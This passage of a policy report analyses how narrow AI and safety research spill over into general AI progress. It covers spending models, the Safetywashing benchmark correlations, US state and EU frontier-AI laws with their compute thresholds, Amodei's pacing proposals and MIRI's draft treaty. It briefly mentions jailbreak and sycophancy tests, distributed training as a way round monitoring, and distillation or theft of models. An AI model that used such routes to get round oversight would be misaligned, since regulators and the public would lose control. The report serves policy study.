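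Tool AI covers more than narrow AI, so work on it could also contribute to general AI. Aguirre expects companies to stop enlarging their models and to make smaller ones "better, more diverse, and more specialized". Adapting a small model to read hospital scans is narrow research, but making small models better often involves research on general methods. Such research could gradually weaken any legal limit on training computation meant to keep AI systems as tools. For example, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would let developers stay within the limit and get a model that would once have needed ten times as much computation.

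Aguirre also proposes combining several components, none of them close to general AI, into a system that is general and capable but under strict human control. Methods for combining components this way would probably interest people who want to build general AI without that control.

### Redirecting money and adding money

A common objection to favouring narrow AI is that nearly all AI research brings general AI closer. Even if a project produces no reusable technique, it may train engineers or pay for chips, and enough narrow systems could together cover most of what people do. The usual reply is that some research contributes far more than other research. Translation research produced the Transformer, while Pangu-Weather's correction for latitude has no use in a language model. Both claims can be true, so settling the argument requires estimating how much different projects contribute.

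A small model, with invented numbers, makes the dispute more exact. Let F be yearly spending on general AI, N yearly spending on narrow AI, and s the spillover rate, the progress toward general AI from a dollar of narrow research relative to a dollar of general research. Yearly progress toward general AI is

G = F + sN

Suppose F and N are both 100 and s is 0.2. Progress is then 100 + 20 = 120 units a year, and narrow research supplies 20 of those units, or about 17 per cent. At that rate, if general AI needs 1,200 units in total, it arrives in ten years.

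| Change in yearly spending | F | N | G | Years to reach 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 120 | 10.0 |
| Move 50 from general to narrow | 50 | 150 | 80 | 15.0 |
| Add 50 of new money to narrow | 100 | 150 | 130 | 9.2 |
| Cut general by 50 | 50 | 100 | 70 | 17.1 |
| Cut narrow by 50 | 100 | 50 | 110 | 10.9 |

Moving 50 in funding from general to narrow AI cuts progress by a third and delays general AI by five years. Adding 50 in new funding to narrow AI raises progress by 8 per cent and brings general AI forward by about nine months. Both policies increase narrow research by the same amount, so a politician could describe either as favouring narrow AI, but they have opposite effects on progress toward general AI.

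The size of each effect depends on s, which nobody has measured for AI. If s were 0.01, moving the money would cut progress by 49 per cent and adding new money would raise it by 0.5 per cent. If s were 0.8, moving the money would cut progress by 6 per cent and adding new money would raise it by 22 per cent. Moving money slows general AI whenever s is below 1, meaning that a dollar of narrow research helps general AI less than a dollar spent on it directly. This holds even if, as the objection goes, all AI research helps general AI. But if the objection is right, new money for narrow research can't slow general AI unless something else changes.

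Favouring narrow AI could slow general AI by drawing investment and engineers away from it. If each new dollar for narrow AI advances general AI as much as s dollars spent on it directly, but also draws d dollars away from it, the net effect on progress is equivalent to changing general AI spending by s − d dollars. With s at 0.2, a subsidy slows general AI only if each dollar draws away more than 20 cents. This could happen if the number of good engineers were fixed and narrow AI companies hired them away. It is less likely if investors expect general models to overtake specialised ones, as GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT on most financial tests.

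Aguirre proposes stopping the most advanced general systems, which would free money and talent for other work, and investing in AI for science through a national programme. In this model, only the prohibition slows general AI. The science programme might be worth having for its own sake, but if it went ahead and the prohibition failed, general AI would arrive slightly sooner.

### What the model leaves out

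A single spillover rate hides large differences between projects. Suppose half of the narrow spending has a rate of 0.39 and the other half a rate of 0.01, so that the average is still 0.2. New spending of 50 on the first kind would raise progress by 16 per cent, while the same amount spent on the second would raise it by 0.4 per cent. Moving 50 from general AI to the second kind would cut progress by 41 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at the average rate. A government that could distinguish the two kinds could expand a lot of narrow research with almost no risk of speeding up general AI.

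The history of the field offers some help in judging which narrow research is likely to contribute to general AI. Methods built around the geometry of proteins or the shape of the Earth are hard to reuse for text, but ways to train networks, spread them over many chips or handle long sequences are easier to reuse, whatever task they were first tested on. Rolnick and colleagues' distinction between application-driven and methods-driven research may therefore be a better guide to spillovers than the task named in a paper's title.

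Even so, the spillovers may come from very few projects. If one project in 400 produced progress toward general AI worth 80 times its cost and the other 399 produced none, the average rate would again be 0.2. A programme of 50 such projects would usually contribute nothing, but about one time in eight it would produce something like the Transformer. The Transformer came from research on machine translation, which looked like an ordinary application in 2014, and an official choosing harmless fields to support could easily have picked it.

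The formula also assumes that a narrow idea is worth the same however much developers spend on general AI. Many ideas are worth little without large-scale training, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation. A version in which spending on general AI multiplies the value of narrow ideas is

G = F × (1 + sN / 100)

With the original numbers, G is still 120, and adding 50 to narrow research raises it to 130. But moving 50 from general to narrow research now lowers G to 50 × 1.3 = 65, a fall of 46 per cent instead of 33. If this version is closer to the truth, redirecting money works better than the simpler formula implies, because it removes the large training runs that make narrow ideas valuable.

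Researchers would still publish new ideas while large training runs were scarce, and a developer who later got the money or permission for one could use several years of those ideas at once. Part of the delay would then disappear quickly, so the benefit depends on what people do with the time.

Profits and people can also move from narrow products to general projects. If a company puts 20 cents into general AI for every extra dollar it spends on narrow products, the effective spillover rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Moving 50 from general to narrow work then cuts progress by 25 per cent instead of 33, and adding 50 to narrow work raises it by 17 per cent instead of 8. Chip sales can also support general AI. Aguirre expects an industry of smaller models to keep buying huge amounts of specialised hardware, and chipmakers could use the revenue to develop chips that also train large models. Video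 game sales funded the early development of GPUs in this way.

The last omission is that the benefits of narrow AI depend partly on general AI. AlphaFold 2, Pangu-Weather and BloombergGPT all borrowed from language or image models, and citations suggest that narrow fields rely increasingly on general methods. If 100 is spent on each kind of AI, and each dollar spent on general AI helps narrow AI half as much as a dollar spent on it directly, narrow progress starts at 100 + 50 = 150. Moving 50 from general to narrow AI raises it to 150 + 25 = 175, so 50 per cent more spending on narrow AI produces only 17 per cent more progress. Aguirre may be right that existing models have many unused applications, which would soften this loss for some years, but it would matter more as those applications ran out.

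### Side effects of safety research

Safety research can also spill over into progress toward general AI. Training on human preferences, for example, began partly as a way to control AI, but it also made chatbots much more useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". It explains that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please users across many tasks tends to make it more capable.

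Hendrycks and Mazeika also give the example of truthfulness, which combines accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as the evidence justifies) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Accuracy is an ordinary measure of capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a two-step test. Researchers should first measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then how much it improves general capability, using scores such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy, making models safer than they would have become through general progress alone.

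Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build such models anyway, and that many neglected safety problems don't require them. They are also sceptical of laboratories that trust their own motives and so want to race ahead, since a lasting lead is hard to secure and the same resources could fund safety research.

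However, their suggestion that researchers improve the ratio of safety to capability can favour the less valuable project. Suppose one project adds 2 units of safety and no capability, while another adds 12 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, but the second is more valuable unless a unit of capability does more harm than 10 units of safety do good. A rule against any capability side effects would reject the second project however small the harm.

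### Safety tests that follow capability

Applying the two-step test requires a safety score that measures something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests do. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, language and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

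| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
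| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first four safety tests follow capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. QuALITY is on the list because researchers have used it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. About half the safety tests Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

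The choice of formula can decide whether a test has this problem. Suppose a model states a confidence c in its answers and is right with probability p. The Brier score, a common measure of how well confidence matches results, is on average

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where lower is better. Take one model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, which makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20.

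These correlations show that more capable models score better on certain safety tests. They don't measure the effect in the other direction, which is how much safety research speeds up general AI. A method might help a model avoid misconceptions without making it any better at mathematics, even though the two abilities usually improve together. Measuring the side effect requires testing a model's capability before and after applying a single safety method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often abandon such controls once a test becomes popular. They therefore want new tests designed to separate safety from capability, and they want every new safety test to be reported with its correlation with capability.

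Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the label "safety" is a poor guide to spillovers. They note that people tend to treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, which means judging its aim by who produced it (the institutional test). Grant applicants and companies also have reasons to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. A law or funder that exempted any research labelled "safety" would let through some research that mainly improves capability.

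### How much the side effects matter

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, thinks the concern is often exaggerated. In a passage quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he argues that imitating good answers works nearly as well, that others would increasingly have developed preference training anyway, and that safety research usually contributes only a small part of total progress in capability. The post calls the second argument dangerous. Markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard to exploit every opportunity. The post says machine learning falls short of this, so a useful idea could go unused for some time.

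The InstructGPT experiments give some support to both sides. Training by imitation alone produced usable but worse models, so without preference training, chatbots would probably still have existed but been less helpful for a while.

Rough arithmetic also supports Christiano on the total. If a tenth of researchers work on safety and each contributes a tenth as much to capability as one of the others, safety research accounts for about 1 per cent of capability progress (1 unit in every 91). This argument has the same weakness as the one about narrow research, because an average of a tenth could hide one technique that matters more than all the others combined.

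Some researchers reject the idea that safety research and capability research should be kept apart. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* points to past and present projects that advanced both, and encourages people to look for more. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses how disaster might come from AI systems that produce plausible but poor work, rather than from systems that scheme against people. If so, safety and capability researchers share an interest in making AI more reliable. The post also accepts that most research affects both safety and capability, and concludes that researchers should keep such work secret or disclose it carefully.

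By 2026 the dispute had become practical. Some safety researchers wanted to improve particular abilities, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI systems could do more of the safety research themselves. Critics replied that any method for teaching a model to reason about questions whose answers can't be checked would also help it do AI research. Experiments on transfer between subjects don't settle this. Cheng and colleagues found that only some skills needed direct practice, but philosophy was not among the six subjects they tested.

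A collection of philosophical questions and marked answers should be less likely to speed up general AI than a new training method, because other developers can apply a method to any subject. For the same reason, funders of narrow AI who want little spillover could favour data and tools for one field over new ways to train networks. They could also have someone try each promising technique on a small general model before publication. That trial would catch techniques that already help a small model, but it could miss those whose advantage appears only at a larger scale.

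## Laws that apply only to the largest AI developers

To favour narrow research, a government would have to judge thousands of projects. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried the simpler approach of setting rules for companies that train very large general models. These laws cover almost no narrow research. A technique developed outside the rules can therefore later make regulated models more capable, much as attention, first used in translation research, later improved general models. Whether this weakens a law depends on the law's purpose.

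### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so the law doesn't cover a program that only forecasts weather, however much computation it takes. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

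New York's first version of its RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computation. The cost test would have exempted more models each year as computation got cheaper. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

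| Law | Computation threshold | Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ FLOP for the heaviest duties | None | August 2025 |

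California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, among other things (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A start-up that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations but earned $50 million would have to publish the report but not the plan.

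New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York also exempts academic research, and its legislators dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the other two states have no equivalent requirement. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

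The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

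The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A university group studying a new kind of attention therefore has no duties under the Act, and neither does a large company running the same experiment. But a company that plans to sell a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will take more than 10²⁵ operations, so the notice may be due before training ends.

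### What the laws are for

None of these laws is meant to slow general AI. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology. In its statement of intent for the RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, New York's legislature similarly calls for more transparency and for developers to take care in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

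Under these laws, it hardly matters where an idea came from. Suppose a machine translation group publishes a better replacement for byte-pair encoding and a covered company uses it in its next model. The company must assess and report on that model just as if its own staff had invented the method, and the state never needs to know the group exists. This is an advantage over trying to predict which narrow projects will matter, since neither citations nor a paper's stated task predicts that reliably.

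In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law to do this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part commentary on the essay, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

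*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the outline's five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The last two parts deal directly with speed.

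One proposal is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The other would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computation that companies spend on capability research, but Parekh reports that he now prefers capability levels because they reward a company for making its models safer.

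Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in *National Review*, that the proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Some of the company's critics nonetheless support parts of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

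### How falling costs erode a threshold

A threshold measured in operations is a proxy for capability, and better methods increase the capability that a given number of operations can produce. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. That is a twenty-seventh of the American threshold and less than half of the European one, so a company could then train an equally capable model without meeting either definition.

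Threefold a year is a round number close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. Two 2026 studies described earlier imply slower rates. Mertens and colleagues attribute a 7.5-fold gain over 29 months to methods shared across the industry, or 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying Patel and Han's separate gains from data and from model recipes gives 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

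| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10²⁶ FLOP becomes after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 2.3-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |

The true rate could be higher than any of these. Patel and Han used small models, Mertens and colleagues' figure excludes methods that companies kept private, and neither study covers 2026. But even at the slowest rate, the computation needed for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall most of the way to the European threshold within three years.

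How much this matters depends on whether lawmakers are worried about the leading models or about a particular dangerous capability. The leading models will stay above the law's computation threshold, because their developers' use of computation has grown much faster than methods have improved. But if lawmakers are worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger stays the same when such a model takes less computation to train, and the law stops covering new models that can do it.

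Narrow research probably causes only a small part of this erosion. Between 8 and 25 per cent of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue came from narrow work. If narrow research accounts for the same share of the threefold yearly gain, measured in logarithms, then without it a tenfold fall would take 2.3 to 2.8 years instead of 2.1. Stopping all narrow research would therefore keep a threshold useful for two to eight months longer. Two months is the better estimate for the near future, since at most 8 per cent of the techniques from 2020 onward were narrow. Most of the erosion comes from people working on general models, including staff at the covered companies, who publish methods that smaller developers then use.

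Lawmakers can respond by lowering the threshold, but the law then covers more companies. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026, set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 10²⁵ cost $10 million, and many start-ups can raise that much. The price per operation also keeps falling, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, even as models below it gain more of the capabilities that once required training above it.

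Sacks's objection and the worry about erosion are therefore both correct. A revenue threshold would exempt start-ups, including any that built a dangerous model. Revising the rules regularly helps somewhat. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The European Commission can change its threshold as methods improve, and can also apply the heaviest duties to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. A rule based on measured capability, like the one Amodei prefers, avoids these thresholds but needs tests that people trust, and someone must decide which small developers' models to test.

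### Ideas that accumulate while large companies wait

The other weakness affects only rules meant to slow progress. A transparency law works just as well when people outside the covered companies have a good idea. But if covered companies have to pause while everyone else continues, they can adopt whatever the others have published as soon as the pause ends.

Suppose a quarter of all improvement in methods comes from outside the covered companies, and those companies stop all capability research for 90 days. Outsiders would still make about 22 days' worth of progress, so the halt would set the companies back 68 days instead of 90. If the outside share were 8 per cent, they would lose 83 days. After a two-year halt with an outside share of a quarter, they could adopt six months' worth of new methods at once.

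This example is harsher than Amodei's proposal, which would let companies continue capability research with their older models. It also assumes that the outside share stays fixed, but a long halt could raise that share if researchers left the covered companies for universities or start-ups where they could keep working.

The main reply is that outsiders can't get the full value of their ideas. If an idea's advantage grows with computation as fast as the Transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a group with a thousandth of a large company's computation would see only about a tenth of the advantage the company would, and might not notice that the idea was important. If most large gains work this way, progress still depends on the companies that can afford the biggest training runs, and a rule that delays those runs also delays the benefit of everyone else's ideas.

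That reply holds for as long as the rule lasts. The backlog can still build up, because an idea that looked modest in a university's experiments can prove valuable once a large company is free to try it. The reply also depends on the type of idea. Better training data, for example, might help small models more than large ones.

### How far behind the others are

If developers not covered by these laws were years behind the leaders, slowing the leaders would be almost enough to slow general AI. The best public evidence on the size of the gap comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten each open-weight model's benchmark score.

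| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, while the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because no better open model appeared in the next 29 days. The figure therefore depends a good deal on the date of the comparison.

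Other estimates are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete on half its attempts. The closed models' task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Epoch AI's average, which Mozilla also cites, is about four months.

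All these figures could be too low, since companies may reach a score privately months before they release a model. The figures also depend on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. Raschka used an index meant for comparisons over time, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

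A lag of three or four months is not much longer than the 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's range. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China. One of these companies could lose the lead if it alone had to wait 90 days.

If the leaders slowed down, their followers might slow down too, because some of them use distillation, which means they train their models on the answers of the leaders' models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress depends on distillation and theft. If most of it does, the gap would stay roughly the same during a slowdown, but if little of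 it does, Moonshot could catch up within months.

The lag also shows that the serious competitors are developers of large general models, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so it has the heaviest duties under the state laws if it trained any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rules can also apply to open-weight developers. None of the models near the frontier came from a group working on translation or weather, which suggests that a rule meant to slow general AI is more likely to be undermined by a general developer it doesn't cover than by narrow research.

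### Regulating companies instead of models or research

The state laws use the 10²⁶ threshold to identify models and the revenue threshold to identify companies. Some arguments for relying more on company-based criteria have become stronger as developers use their models internally.

A rule tied to release comes too late if a model causes harm, or if someone steals it, while still inside the company. Oversight of the company can cover its security, its staff's access to models and its use of AI in its own research. Amodei's evaluators would oversee these continuously. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares them to the examiners bank supervisors place inside banks. A supervisor can look at the whole business, so a bank gains little by moving a risk from one product to another. Similarly, an AI company could not escape oversight by splitting its work across several models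 that each stayed just below a threshold.

Laws that apply only to the largest developers are also cheaper and easier to enforce than laws on research. Few companies can train a frontier model, and they have offices, accounts and large data centres that regulators can inspect. Research takes place in thousands of groups, and a government can't recall an idea after it is published. Leaving research alone also protects most narrow projects, which contribute nothing to general AI.

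Critics disagree about whether such laws reach too far or not far enough. Sacks objected mainly to which companies Anthropic's draft bill covered, and accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they were limited to companies truly at the frontier. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

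Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can build. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models while having almost no sales, and the heaviest duties in the three state laws would not apply to it. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but not a small company that fine-tuned a downloaded model for a dangerous purpose, which may be the company a government most wants to find.

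Amodei similarly argues against relying on voluntary promises because one company breaking them is enough to put the public at risk. A law that covers every large company in one country but none elsewhere has the same weakness. He would deal with China through controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, and measures against theft and distillation. These restrict outsiders' access to computation and models, but not their ideas. Restricting ideas would require limits on research.

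## A draft treaty that restricts general AI research but permits applied research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Article VIII, one of fifteen, would restrict research on general training methods but leave applied research free. Officials would therefore have to tell the two apart, often years before anyone knew what a technique was good for.

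### Limits on training and chips

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws and about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of one could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

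A new Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and either country could veto its decisions. The body would keep a list of approved techniques, and monitored runs could use only those. The list is a second safeguard against spillovers, because if a translation group legally published a better kind of network, nobody could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the body approved it. The body could also exempt applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the ban on the largest runs.

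The treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents of chips in one place or on one fast network to register the chips and keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore do modest experiments unobserved, but a banned run would be impractical.

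Like the thresholds in existing laws, these limits would weaken as methods improved. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in four years 16 H100s would need only nine days to reach a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. They also worry about sudden advances like the Transformer, and about kinds of AI that need far fewer chips than neural networks. They argue that without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

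### Whether scarce computation would stop new ideas

Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so limits on chips might slow research without any rule about its subject. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, tested this with the catalogue of 36 techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap at the computation used to train GPT-2, around 10²¹ FLOP, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips.

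The draft's training limits are looser than the first of those caps. No paper in the catalogue used as much as 10²⁴ FLOP across all its experiments, and 24 of the 36 used less than 10²². The three clearly narrow techniques (byte-pair encoding, SentencePiece and the Transformer) were among those that used the least computation. Limits on computation therefore do least to restrict the research whose wider uses are hardest to foresee.

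Barnett's result may overstate what a cap would prevent. Researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments, give up on weak ideas sooner and let their machines run for longer. They might also turn to ideas that take less computation to develop.

But it may also understate the effect, because papers rarely report the computation spent on failed attempts, and the later tests that persuade developers to adopt an idea can take far more computation than the first ones. Closed models may also use techniques that needed larger experiments. Newer techniques would be more vulnerable to a cap, since the median one would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if recent trends continue. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that governments would need legal measures as well.

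### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capability or reduce the computation it needs
- methods for spreading training across many sites, which could help developers avoid monitoring
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The Coalition Technical Body would class each restricted project as prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

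The draft treaty would permit research on a specific application as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. A reviewer can check what a project is for by reading the proposal, much as in the stated-task test, but the project's effect on general AI may take years to appear. Some projects are also hard to classify. It is unclear, for example, whether a new kind of network tested only on translation is a method for training general-purpose AI or a harmless application.

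Article VIII restricts only large improvements, but its commentary argues for prohibiting all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. On that reading, the rule could cover even Sennrich and colleagues' work on byte-pair encoding, since they wanted a small vocabulary partly to save time and memory. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restriction narrow, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The technical body could change which research is restricted as the field changed, and its director could make immediate changes lasting up to 30 days.

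### Four past papers under Article VIII

In the following exercise, devised for this report, a hypothetical reviewer applies the text of Article VIII, without the broader commentary, to four papers when they appeared, knowing only what the field knew at the time. The computation figures for the first three papers are Barnett's. The figure for the fourth is a rough estimate based on the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each word-piece.

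| Paper | Stated purpose | Computation (FLOP) | Probable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Translating rare words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | Permitted |
| The Transformer, 2017 | Better and faster translation | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Probably permitted, perhaps monitored |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Faster training of Transformers | 6 × 10²⁰ | Restricted |
| DeepSeekMath, 2024 | Mathematical reasoning | 2 × 10²² | Mathematics permitted, GRPO probably restricted |

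Byte-pair encoding would almost certainly have passed as applied research. Sennrich and colleagues described their main goal as translation with an unlimited vocabulary. They also mentioned earlier work that split words into syllables for language models, so a reviewer could have guessed the method would be useful beyond translation. But in 2015 the reviewer would have had little reason to think language models would lead to general AI.

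The Transformer is the hardest case. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in their abstract that it "generalizes well to other tasks". With little adjustment, it scored 91.3 on parsing English grammar, just behind the 91.7 of the best specialised program trained on the same data. A reviewer who noticed this and the plans to extend it to images and sound could have asked to monitor any further work. But a program that translates and parses is not general-purpose AI, and the measured saving in computation over the best rival was only about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a much larger advantage, but it appears only at a scale that nobody had tried in 2017. The reviewer would probably have let the paper through.

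*FlashAttention* (2022) would probably have failed review under the treaty. Dao, Fu and colleagues set out to speed up Transformers in general, and their method trained GPT-2 three times as fast as a widely used program did. GPT-3 was already two years old, so the method's use in general models was obvious. A reviewer might still have been unsure whether a threefold gain was large enough for Article VIII.

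FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention but moves much less data in and out of a GPU's slower memory. In one test with GPT-2, Dao and colleagues cut that traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, while the number of operations rose by 13 per cent. The draft's training thresholds would have missed this gain because they count operations.

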